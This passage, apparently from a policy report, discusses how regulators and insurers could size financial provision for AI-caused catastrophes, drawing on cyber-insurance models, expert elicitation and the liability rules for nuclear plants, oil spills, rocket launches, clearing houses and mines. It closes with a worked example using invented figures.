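The average rises too. With an exponent of 1, each tenfold band of losses adds about $23 million to it. Incidents costing $10 million to $100 million are 10,000 times as common as those costing $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the two groups add the same amount to the average. When *H* is $1 trillion, the worst 0.5% of incidents account for 54% of the average loss. An insurer could see 100 incidents with none that severe, and would then probably conclude that its premiums were too high.

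The estimated loss also depends on the number of incidents. At five a year, the 1-in-200 yearly loss would be about $5 billion with the lower limit and $10 billion with the higher one.

The exponent is also uncertain. If it were 1.5 instead of 1, with a $1 trillion limit, the 99.5th percentile would be about $340 million and the expected shortfall about $1 billion. Past losses will not resolve this uncertainty soon. An estimate of 1.25 from 20 incidents would have a standard error of about 0.28, so both 1 and 1.5 would fit the data.

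### Existing estimates and their basis

Cyber insurers have for years estimated losses from failures that affect many policyholders at once. Insurance Journal (2019) reported estimates by CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter of $14.3 billion for a long outage at a major cloud provider and more than $22 billion for a large-scale loss of data. According to Carrier Management (2019), the modellers ran a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio of typical policies through each scenario, and business interruption accounted for 92% of the insured cost of a longer cloud outage. The figures are old and count only insured losses, but AI modellers could use the same method to estimate losses from a model outage.

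CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) estimates the chance of a bad year for cyber insurers, measured by the loss ratio, or claims as a share of premiums. The company's model gives a 25% chance that the ratio will be ten percentage points worse than planned, a 10% chance that it will be 20 points worse, and a chance in the low single digits of percent that it will be 30 points worse. The American industry's average ratio rose by 30 points in 2019, when ransomware spread quickly. That is a reason to doubt the smallest probability, though one such year does not refute the model. The figures also describe cyber insurance as a whole, and CyberCube was still working out whether advances in AI would help attackers more than defenders.

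The best-known figure for an AI catastrophe comes from Trout and colleagues, who warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years. Instead of modelling an AI disaster, they reasoned from cyberattack scenarios that other researchers published in 2014 and 2015, and from the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers withdrew terrorism cover and building projects stopped.

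The comparison with the 2001 attacks supports a smaller number. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of those attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, 2.7 times the $56 billion of direct damage from lost lives and property. At the same ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total cost of $270 billion. A total of several trillion would require a much deeper slump, for example if investors abandoned AI at the same moment. That could happen, but a financial provision would not have to cover it, because courts rarely make anyone pay for a recession. The $100 billion of direct damage is therefore the more useful figure here, though it is an assumption.

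Xu and colleagues estimate much smaller losses in much more detail. Their unit is one task that an agent performs for one customer, with the trace, or log, of every action it took. Software scores each action by how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and three other features, then combines the scores with the value of what the customer has at stake. The premium is

*(1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases,*

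where θ and λ are loadings that the insurer chooses. With an expected loss of $1,000, a worst-case average of $15,000, θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the premium is $1,950. Unlike a multiplier on everyday claims, the second term makes the price depend on the size of the bad cases.

On 25,000 simulated tasks, this method reduced the average pricing error to $569, from $17,700 when every customer of the same product was charged the same price. At that uniform price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. These results mainly show that customers' stakes differ greatly. Xu and colleagues generated the losses with their own rules because there is no history of settled claims against AI agents, so the $569 does not show how well the method would predict real claims.

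The results on real logs were less encouraging. In 5,000 records of coding agents at work, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study also found that traces can be used to price the risk of an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, but not that of an unrestricted general-purpose agent.

### What terrorism insurance could teach

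Insurers had almost no data on mass terrorism in 2001 either. The next year, Congress created a programme under which the federal government shares insured losses from large attacks. Since 2016, the Treasury has also collected data from insurers in an annual "data call". Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to do the same for AI.

The Treasury writes one detailed scenario, and each insurer works out what it would pay under its own policies. In the scenario for 2026, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore service. The scenario gives the exact coordinates of the crash, so insurers can count the buildings they cover nearby. Each insurer then splits its total into what it would pay and what the government would pay. A contractor collects the answers, then anonymises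 and combines them before passing them on.

All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants released a large amount of radiation and caused losses of more than $240 billion.

An AI stress test for insurers could start with a faulty update to one widely used model. An insurer that covers 400 hospitals may not know that 250 of them use the model, and would have to find out to estimate how much it would owe. The Treasury could then see how much the whole industry would owe, which no single insurer can work out from its own records. If insurers could not identify which customers depended on the model, that would also be useful to know.

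The exercise would estimate how severe losses would be and how they would accumulate, but not how often they would occur. Insurers assume that the attack happens, so their answers do not show whether to expect it once in 50 years or once in 5,000. They also leave out uninsured losses. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes could spread much more widely than the attacks in today's scenarios, but argue that much of the damage would resemble events that insurers already know how to cost, and that only a trial will show how far the method can be extended.

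The terrorism data call is in force, but the AI version is a proposal. As an easier first step, Trout and colleagues suggest that the Treasury base one year's terrorism scenario on an attack that uses AI.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

For frequency, most researchers turn to experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each one multiplies four factors:

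*yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.*

If 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $2 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raised all four figures by half, the expected harm would rise about fivefold, to roughly $100 million a year. A test that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

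Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, from attack data and past cases. They then asked how it would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. For one of the nine attacks, nine security experts answered this question in a modified Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A simulation then drew values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of harm.

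The experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. To cover more attacks, Murray and colleagues also used AI models to simulate experts. The models' estimates of success rates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of total risk were lower, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. An insurer that used AI estimators to save money might therefore underestimate the risk from the most dangerous models.

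Seven of the nine risk models showed more risk with the AI available at the time than without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, aims to extend the method to biological and other weapons, loss of control and manipulation. Most of the testing so far has been on cyberattacks, for which far more past data exists.

GovAI applied a similar approach to one extreme event, a self-spreading program that destroys data, like the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the scarce ingredient in such a worm as a flaw in widely used software that lets it spread without anyone clicking on anything. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers exploit such flaws, the extra damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. In a small survey of security experts and skilled forecasters, the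 median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if the ability to exploit these flaws became widely available. GovAI warns that all the estimates are highly uncertain, but an estimated tripling is more useful to an insurer than a statement that the risk is elevated.

Insurers already use expert surveys. ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* describes one in which CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re questioned 93 specialists to check the assumptions in their cyber catastrophe models. The respondents came disproportionately from American organisations and large companies, so any blind spots they shared would carry over into the models.

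### Are the numbers invented?

Critics of these methods object that if nine experts are guessing, simulating 100,000 years only makes the guess look smoother, and that a figure such as $12.4 billion suggests an accuracy that nobody has. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* gives this view some support. Records of cyber losses are sparse, victims sometimes hide their losses, and most published scenarios use such different methods that readers cannot easily compare them. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

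Supporters of publishing numerical estimates argue that it lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may have estimates that differ a hundredfold without knowing it. If their published estimates are five and 500 attacks a year, they can look for evidence about the number of attackers.

Rough ranges can also be enough to rank risks. Suppose wrong refunds cost a developer's customers between $1 million and $10 million a year on average, and faulty updates between $50 million and $2 billion. The second range is very wide, but all of it is above the first, so the developer should work on updates first. The method fails when ranges overlap. If help with a pathogen could cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion a year on average, nobody can tell from the ranges whether it is a bigger problem than faulty updates.

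An estimate made by multiplying uncertain factors can still be useful. If experts know each of the four attack factors to within a factor of two, and their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by about a factor of four. The $20 million estimate becomes a range of $5 million to $80 million. But if the experts are too optimistic about all four factors, the error could be sixteenfold.

Some evidence suggests that insurers can estimate the risk of rare disasters. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers were rating the risk of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data, and attribute this partly to on-site inspections and specialist engineers. However, reactors change slowly, while an AI model may be out of date within months of its inspection.

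The reply successfully defends comparing risks and finding weak assumptions, but it is less convincing when a regulator has to name a single sum. In the tail calculation, the expected shortfall depends heavily on the largest possible loss, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. Past incidents cannot show whether that limit should be $10 billion or $1 trillion. An estimate should therefore include the results under both limits and the name of the person who chose between them. A company that publishes only one figure may have chosen the limit that favours it.

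## How other hazardous industries fix the amount

Regulators of other hazardous industries have also had to set a single amount with little evidence about the worst accidents. They have used five rules: a flat sum, a measure of size, a probability cut-off, a worst credible case, and the cost of an orderly exit. Current laws use all five, but none of those laws sets an amount for AI.

### A flat sum: nuclear power

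The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the owner of an American nuclear reactor liable, up to a limit, for the damage a radioactive release does to the public. After a severe release, the owner must waive most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove the owner was careless. Two layers of funding cover this liability.

The private layer is $500 million of insurance for each site, the most that insurers sell. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes this as a lifetime total, so claims from one accident reduce what remains for the next. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

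The industry layer pays for damage above $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the cost equally, wherever the accident happened, and they pay nothing into this layer beforehand. The charge is at most about $158 million per reactor:

*95 × $158 million ≈ $15.0 billion.*

With the private layer, the total is $15.5 billion. Some published totals are $16.3 billion because they include a 5% surcharge that owners may have to pay when claims exceed both layers. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an older overview, gives about $12.9 billion because the charge was then $131 million per reactor and the private layer was $450 million. Owners owe nothing above the limit, and Congress decides whether the government will pay.

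The full $15 billion industry layer would take more than six years to collect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, which comes to about $2.3 billion a year for all 95 reactors.

No accident has yet used the industry layer. The largest test of the private layer was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and had paid about $71 million in total by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

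The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The agency calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, about half that amount, because each reactor would trigger its own round of charges. If a single American reactor caused $90 billion of damage, the scheme would cover 18% of it.

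Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy, and they are right that the owner pays nothing for harm above it. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. Few owners of a single plant could raise $16 billion on their own, so the scheme probably increases what victims would collect, even though it caps what the owner owes.

When owners owe a flat sum per unit, the total also depends on what counts as one unit. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as a single reactor, so its owner's maximum charge is $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Owners pay nothing into the industry layer for reactors below 100 megawatts.

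### A measure of size: ships and aircraft

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The act caps a shipowner's liability for a spill at an amount based on the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume, and the owner must prove that it can pay that amount. Since 2023, the limit for a large double-hulled tanker has been $2,500 per gross ton, or $250 million for a ship of 100,000 tons. The Exxon Valdez was roughly that size, and Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up.

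Tonnage is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it is a poor measure of the harm a spill would do. A tanker has the same liability limit beside a fishing ground as in the middle of the ocean.

Airlines follow a similar rule. According to the 2022 figures in *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an American airline must carry at least $300,000 of cover per passenger, assuming 75% of the aircraft's seats are filled. An aircraft with 200 seats therefore needs at least $45 million, plus $20 million for people and property outside it. The $300,000 minimum is low, since the agency that licenses rocket launches, part of the same government department that sets the airline minimum, values each casualty at $3 million.

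### A probability cut-off: rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the amount of cover separately for each launch licence and calls this amount the maximum probable loss. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines it as the largest loss that one can reasonably expect. For members of the public, this includes any loss with a probability of at least one in ten million. For government property and staff, the cut-off is one in 100,000.

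The FAA simulates tens of thousands of possible launch accidents and estimates how many people each would hurt. It then finds the number of casualties at a probability cut-off of one in ten million and multiplies that number by $3 million. For example, if a launch has a one-in-ten-million chance of hurting 30 or more bystanders, the company needs $90 million of cover, plus an amount for damaged property. Actual requirements are often around $100 million.

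The most liability cover a company has to buy is $500 million, or the most available on the world market at a reasonable cost if that is less. The government may pay claims above the required cover, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns operators that the maximum probable loss "is NOT the maximum possible loss".

The FAA chose the cut-off by considering the sums it would produce. In 1996 the agency explained that a cut-off of one in a million would have produced a required sum of zero, which it did not think Congress wanted, so it chose one in ten million. FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), the report of an advisory committee drawn from the aerospace industry, recommends going back to one in a million, partly because the FAA's newer simulations would probably no longer give zero. In the example, the change would cut the required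 cover from $90 million to $15 million. The regulations still set the cut-off at one in ten million in August 2026.

The committee also wants to keep the figure of $3 million per casualty, which has not changed since 1986. It mentions that the federal emergency agency valued a life at $7.5 million in 2020. At that value, the same launch would need $225 million.

In support, the committee points out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no bystander. By the 3/*n* rule, that record shows only that fewer than about three launches in 1,000 injure someone, a rate 30,000 times the cut-off. It therefore doesn't show whether a cut-off of one in a million or one in ten million gives the right sum. The FAA can work with such small probabilities because engineers can calculate where debris would fall and find out how many people live there.

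### A worst credible case: offshore wells and clearing houses

A company that drills for oil in American federal waters must prove that it can pay for the worst spill its well could credibly cause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *How do I determine the worst case oil-spill discharge volume?* sets a well's worst case at four times the oil that would escape in the first 24 hours if nobody controlled the flow. *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes*, a table from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which manages offshore leases, lists the amount required for each volume. A well that could lose 20,000 barrels in the first day has a worst case of 80,000 barrels, so its operator must prove that it can pay $105 million. The required amounts range from $35 million to a maximum of $150 million, which applies above 105,000 barrels.

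The Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 killed 11 workers and cost BP, the well's main owner, about $65 billion, including fines. That is more than 400 times the table's maximum, and the gap comes from three errors multiplied together.

- **Volume.** Government scientists estimated that the well first flowed at about 62,000 barrels a day, which gives a worst case of 248,000 barrels under the rule. But the well flowed for 87 days, and a court later found that 3.19 million barrels had reached the sea, 13 times as many.
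- **Price.** The table allows about $1,000 a barrel at the top of each of its first three bands. BP's bill came to about $20,000 a barrel.
- **The ceiling.** At $1,000 a barrel, 248,000 barrels would require $248 million, but the table stops at $150 million.

The law at the time also limited BP's liability for damages to $75 million, excluding clean-up costs. BP waived the limit and could afford to pay. A driller worth $1 billion would have left others to pay nearly all of the bill. BOEM's *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability* has since raised the limit on damages to $167.8 million to keep up with inflation. Liability for clean-up costs remains unlimited, but the most a company can be required to prove it could pay is still $150 million.

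Clearing houses also use a worst credible case, and they recalculate it constantly. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a financial trade, so that if one goes bankrupt, the other still gets paid. Each member deposits collateral, called margin, which should cover its own losses in at least 99% of cases. Members also pay into a shared default fund for the remaining cases.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties Standard 4* sets out how much money a clearing house must have. A clearing house that is important to several countries, or that handles especially complex trades, must be able to survive the default of the two members that would cost it most in "extreme but plausible market conditions". Others need to survive only one such default. If the three worst members would lose $900 million, $600 million and $400 million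 beyond their margin, a clearing house under the two-member rule needs $1.5 billion and one under the single-member rule needs $900 million. Clearing houses must run stress tests every day, review the scenarios at least monthly, and look for conditions that would exhaust their money.

*Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) describes two defaults that tested these arrangements. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a London clearing house had to close out 66,390 of the bank's trades, with a face value of $9 trillion. This used about a third of the margin Lehman had posted, and no other member lost money.

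In September 2018 a single Norwegian electricity trader, Einar Aas, caused large losses at Nasdaq's clearing house in Sweden. He had bet that German and Nordic power prices would converge, but they moved sharply apart. Selling his position left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this, and the other members lost the remaining €107 million from a default fund of €166 million.

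The margin was too small because Nasdaq had halved it, assuming that the two prices would keep moving together. Nasdaq also charged nothing extra for a position that made up a large share of a shrinking market. The fund had been big enough only since that summer. Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reports that it held €74 million in March and that Nasdaq raised it twice, the second time on 1 September, days before the default. At the March level, the fund and Nasdaq's €7 million would have fallen €33 million short, although a further layer of capital and a general fund were also available. FIA's *Deconstructing default* reports that the members refilled the fund within a week.

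Clearing houses rarely fail. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three collapses in 50 years, in 1974, 1983 and 1987. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) tested British clearing houses against a market shock it rated a one-in-3,500 event, along with the default of the two worst members at each. The losses used 19% of the default fund at ICE Clear Europe, which clears oil contracts among others, and 12% at LME Clear, which clears metals. But large positions are expensive to sell in a hurry. When the Bank added that cost, the shares rose to 39% and 53%, according to PostTrade 360's *BoE stress test*. The cost of selling therefore reduced the funds from about five and eight times what the clearing houses needed in the test to about two and a half and two times.

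### The cost of an orderly exit: landfills and mines

Landfills and mines eventually close, so regulators require financial provision for closing them whether or not anything goes wrong. US rules make the owner of a municipal landfill show that it can pay a contractor to cover the site and look after it afterwards, usually for 30 years. If closing costs $20 million and aftercare costs $500,000 a year for 30 years, the owner must provide for $35 million. The estimate has to rise with prices. If costs rose by 4% a year and a regulator left the figure unchanged for 15 years, the work would cost $63 million and the provision would cover 56% of it.

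Coal companies must likewise post bonds before they mine, to pay for restoring the land. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that state and federal agencies held about $10.2 billion in these bonds. The think tank IEEFA reports that 76% of the total came from surety companies, which promise to pay if the mining company does not, and that the GAO had doubts about whether all of them could pay. Another 12%, or $1.2 billion, was self-bonding, which is guaranteed only by the mining company's own promise to pay.

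The bonds failed when the industry declined. Canary Media cites a count of more than 50 bankrupt coal companies in a decade, and quotes a critic who says regulators often set bonds too low to pay for restoring the mines. According to ProPublica's *West Virginians could get stuck cleaning up coal industry messes*, West Virginia has about $1 billion for restoring mines, including the companies' bonds, and environmental groups expect the cost to be far higher. One company there grew by collecting the permits of bankrupt mining firms, which left it with many of the unfunded obligations.

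By then it was too late to ask for more. Savage (2022) told Congress that coal companies rarely had spare cash for larger deposits and that surety companies were reluctant to take on more bonds. A regulator that wants money for closure costs therefore has to collect it while the business is still profitable. Self-bonding survives, partly because some states that stopped allowing it left existing self-bonds in place. The GAO asked Congress to abolish it at coal mines, but a 2024 bill to do so died in committee, and nothing had replaced the bill by February 2026.

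### What each rule needs and how it errs

| Rule | Data it needs | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | The number of payers and the amount that insurers will sell | Too low for the worst accidents, and the same for careful and careless operators |
| Measure of size | One figure from the operator's records | Too low for small operators with dangerous products, too high for large harmless ones |
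| Probability cut-off | A tested model of accidents, with probabilities | Either way, and badly if the model is wrong; always leaves out losses beyond the cut-off |
| Worst credible case | A scenario, up-to-date exposures and the time needed to stop the harm | Too low when the planners rule out what later happens |
| Orderly exit | The price of the work and the date it will start | Too low as costs rise and the company weakens; covers no harm to outsiders |

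The amounts of private insurance required for nuclear plants and rocket launches depend more on how much insurers will sell than on the possible harm. Nuclear plants must buy as much as insurers will sell, and the requirement for launches is capped at $500 million or the most that insurers will sell at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. A regulator that sets an amount this way should also publish its estimate of the harm, so that everyone can see the gap between the two.

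Regulated companies also push the amounts down. The launch industry wants a looser cut-off, critics accuse state regulators of being lenient with coal companies, and the BIS article mentions suggestions that competitive pressure sometimes affects how clearing houses set margins. No comparable group pushes the other way, because future victims do not yet know they will be harmed. This is a reason to write the method into law and have someone outside the industry recalculate the result.

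Unlike the other rules, the worst-case rule has errors that are easy to find afterwards. The Deepwater Horizon figures show that the planners' largest mistake about volume was in estimating the time needed to stop the well. Regulators could correct that estimate by measuring how long recovery takes in rehearsals and real incidents, without a new theory of risk.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

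Several writers want an AI version of the nuclear layers. Trout (2024) gives the fullest argument for the comparison in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Both industries face rare disasters of unknown size, so insurers cannot set prices from past claims and have to study how accidents happen. A single pool of insurers sells nuclear liability cover, so it can pay for inspections and safety research without competitors benefiting for free, and reactor owners who dislike its advice can't switch insurers.

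The reactor owners also police one another through their mutual insurer, which requires its members to join an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout describes how this body, after its warnings about a utility were ignored, took them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. An owner who may have to pay $158 million for someone else's accident has good reason to support such inspections.

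Ninety-five reactors share the industry layer, but perhaps only 5 to 15 AI developers would have systemic-risk duties in the EU. Ten developers would have to pay $1.5 billion each to raise the same $15 billion, and the one that caused the accident might be bankrupt and unable to pay. Having that much money at risk would give developers a strong reason to monitor each other, but monitoring would require them to show their most valuable secrets to competitors.

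The NRC also knows where every reactor is, and it licenses each one, inspects it and can shut it down. A frontier model that runs only on its developer's computers is similar, since one company controls it and a regulator would know where to send inspectors. Published weights are different because nobody keeps a list of the copies. A nuclear scheme makes the plant's owner the only party liable, which is simple because a reactor has one owner. If a stranger retrains a downloaded model and uses it in an attack, holding only the original developer liable would free the stranger from liability, while holding only the stranger liable would usually recover no money.

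Cause is also easier to establish after a nuclear accident, because instruments detect radiation and investigators can usually trace a large release to one plant. A cyberattack may leave no evidence of which AI model was used, so a fund that pays only for harm from covered models would need its own investigators and a standard of proof for doubtful cases.

Because the cause of a nuclear accident is clear, insurers can also divide the risk neatly. Every other American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, because the Price-Anderson scheme pays for them. An equally broad exclusion for AI would badly hurt ordinary customers, because so many products now include AI. A hospital could lose its cover for a wrong dose because software had drafted the note. The law would have to separate catastrophes from everyday errors, and draw that line as carefully as the rule that counts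 six reactor modules as one reactor.

The industry layer also works only if the other owners still have money when their payments are due, a weakness that AI would share. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined the NRC's insurance requirements for plants that belong to limited liability companies, which may own little besides the plant itself. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for years, including undamaged ones, so their owners lost income just as the costs of the accident were growing. If a catastrophe led governments to suspend every model similar to the one that caused it, the remaining developers would lose their revenue in the same months that they owed their shares. Paying into a fund beforehand would avoid this but would tie up the money.

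The nuclear scheme is therefore a reasonable guide for a few large developers that keep their models on their own computers. It fits open-weight models badly, because a regulator could require cover before a developer publishes the weights but would have no site to inspect or close afterwards.

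## Setting the amount for harm, dependency and stage

No law in force sets the amount of financial provision for an AI deployment, so a regulator would have to work one out from the rules other industries use. The following example, with invented probabilities and costs, shows how those rules could be combined. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent to 300 utilities and hospitals, where it schedules maintenance, orders parts and adjusts equipment. The developer and its outside testers agree on three things that could go badly wrong in a year.

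| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse: attackers hijack one customer's agent and use it to damage other organisations' systems | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Shared fault: a bad update reaches every customer at once | 2% | $400 million | $8 million |
| Mass-casualty misuse: someone steals the model and uses it to help kill thousands of people | 0.01% | $50 billion | $5 million |

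### Four candidate sums

Over 10,000 such years, cyber misuse would happen in about 100, a shared fault in 200 and mass-casualty misuse in one. Years with two of these events are rare enough to ignore. The losses would total $330 billion, so the expected loss is $33 million a year.

The worst 50 years are 0.5% of the total. One of them has a loss of $50 billion, and the other 49 have losses of $2 billion each. The smallest loss in this group, $2 billion, is the 1-in-200 loss. The average, about $3 billion, is the expected shortfall. The largest, $50 billion, is about 1,500 times the expected loss.

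The expected loss of $33 million a year would suit a yearly charge, because a fund that collected that amount from this developer would break even in the very long run. A reserve of $33 million would be nearly useless, because one case of cyber misuse would exhaust it after paying less than 2% of the damage.

A provision of $2 billion would pay every claim in 9,999 of the 10,000 years. EU law uses the same 1-in-200 level to set how much capital insurers must hold, so underwriters are used to it. But the figure does not reflect how bad the rarest scenario is.

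The expected shortfall rises when the rarest scenario gets worse, and about a third of the $3 billion comes from that single year. But $3 billion would cover only 6% of the $50 billion event.

If the developer held the full $50 billion, it could pay everyone who was harmed. But that is two and a half times the most cover that Trout thinks one company could buy, so the developer would have to find much of the money itself. Very few companies could do that, and those that could would not necessarily be careful.

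The 1-in-200 loss is probably the best basis for the amount of money required in advance, as long as the regulator publishes the expected shortfall alongside it and controls the rarest scenario by other means.

### Adding dependency

The sums so far cover only damage and injury that the agent causes. Customers also lose money when the agent stops working. If an outage costs each of the 300 customers $200,000 a day and they need ten days to get a fallback working, they lose $600 million in total. If they have rehearsed the fallback and can switch in two days, they lose $120 million.

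The developer may also have to close the service for good. Running it for a 30-day wind-down at $5 million a day, for computing, staff and security, costs $150 million. The whole rule is then

*provision = H + (n × c × d) + (w × t),*

where *H* is the 1-in-200 loss from harm, *n* the number of customers, *c* the daily cost of an outage to each, *d* the days until their fallback works, *w* the daily cost of running the service and *t* the length of the wind-down. In the invented case it gives $2 billion + $600 million + $150 million = $2.75 billion, or $2.27 billion with the rehearsed fallback.

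The parts are added together because one event can cause all three. Suppose attackers hijack an agent and do $2 billion of damage. The developer switches off every agent that evening, and customers go without for ten days. By then the victims have sued and sales have stopped, so the developer decides to close. Its customers' fallbacks will not last, so it has to run a restricted version for a month while they move to another product.

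Adding the amounts for harm and interruption would overstate the need if outages came only from causes unrelated to hijackings. An outage with a 2% annual chance and a hijacking with a 1% annual chance would then occur in the same year about once in 5,000 years. Most contracts would leave customers to bear the interruption loss, so a law requiring the provision to cover it would have to override those terms.

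Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover to cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At that price, a rehearsal that reduces the cover needed by $480 million would save the developer $29 million to $48 million a year, enough to pay for a good deal of practice.

### A first stage of 30 customers

Suppose the developer starts with 30 vetted customers. A shared fault now costs $40 million and an outage $60 million, a tenth of the earlier figures. The wind-down might cost $1 million a day, or $30 million in all, since security and engineering costs don't fall in proportion to sales.

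The risk from misuse does not shrink in the same way. Someone who steals the model could kill as many people as before and doesn't have to be a customer, so the mass-casualty scenario still has a 0.01% chance and a $50 billion loss. A hijacked agent could also still do $2 billion of damage to outsiders, but the chance of a hijacking may change. With a tenth as many agents to attack, it might fall to 0.1%. But if a determined group needs only one careless customer and would find one among 30 as easily as among 300, it stays near 1%.

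| | 300 customers | 30 customers, hijacking as likely as before | 30 customers, hijacking a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-200 loss from harm | $2 billion | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Ten-day interruption | $600 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Wind-down | $150 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Total | $2.75 billion | $2.09 billion | $130 million |

The first stage needs either $2.09 billion or $130 million, depending on the disputed probability of cyber misuse. The lower figure looks far too low for a model that could still cause $50 billion of harm. It results from a probability of 0.1%, which is below the 0.5% cut-off, so the formula leaves out cyber misuse altogether. The expected shortfall from harm at that probability is still about $1.4 billion, ten times the provision. Having fewer customers should therefore automatically reduce the sums for faults and dependency,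 but the sum for misuse should fall only when there is evidence that misuse has become less likely.

### Letting test results change the sum

Outside tests can supply that evidence. Suppose that, before testing, assessors think the agent's defences are equally likely to be strong or weak. The yearly chance of cyber misuse is 0.2% if they are strong and 1.8% if they are weak, which averages to the 1% in the first table. A skilled team of hired attackers would break through weak defences nine times in ten and strong ones one time in ten.

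If the team fails to break through, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, cuts the chance that the defences are weak from 50% to 10%. The yearly chance of misuse becomes

*(10% × 1.8%) + (90% × 0.2%) = 0.36%.*

A hurried team might break through weak defences only three times in ten. If it fails, the chance that the defences are weak is still 44%, and the yearly chance of misuse is 0.9%. Both teams would report that they found no way in, but only the skilled team's report justifies a large reduction in the amount.

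Because 0.36% is below 0.5%, the 1-in-200 loss would drop from $2 billion to $400 million, while the expected shortfall would fall only from $3 billion to $2.5 billion. If the 1-in-200 loss set the provision, a developer with an estimate of 0.6% could cut its provision by $1.6 billion by arguing the estimate down to 0.4%, although nobody can tell those two probabilities apart. The regulator should ask testers for a probability range and use the upper end, so that a scenario is excluded only when the whole range is below the cut-off.

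A failed test changes the provision little. If the skilled team breaks in, the chance of misuse rises to 1.64%, but the 1-in-200 loss stays at $2 billion and the expected shortfall at $3 billion, because almost all of the worst 50 years already involved cyber misuse. The expected loss rises from $33 million to about $46 million, which would raise the premium. Because buying more cover would not help, the developer should delay the release until it has fixed the weakness.

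### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the full 300 customers. Both totals include interruption and wind-down.

| Change | Total using the 1-in-200 loss | Total using expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.75 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Shared fault costs twice as much | $2.75 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Fallback takes 2 days | $2.27 billion | $3.2 billion |
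| Fallback takes 20 days | $3.35 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Cyber misuse costs twice as much | $4.75 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Chance of cyber misuse is 0.4% | $1.15 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Mass-casualty misuse is ten times as likely | $2.75 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Mass-casualty misuse costs ten times as much | $2.75 billion | $12.7 billion |

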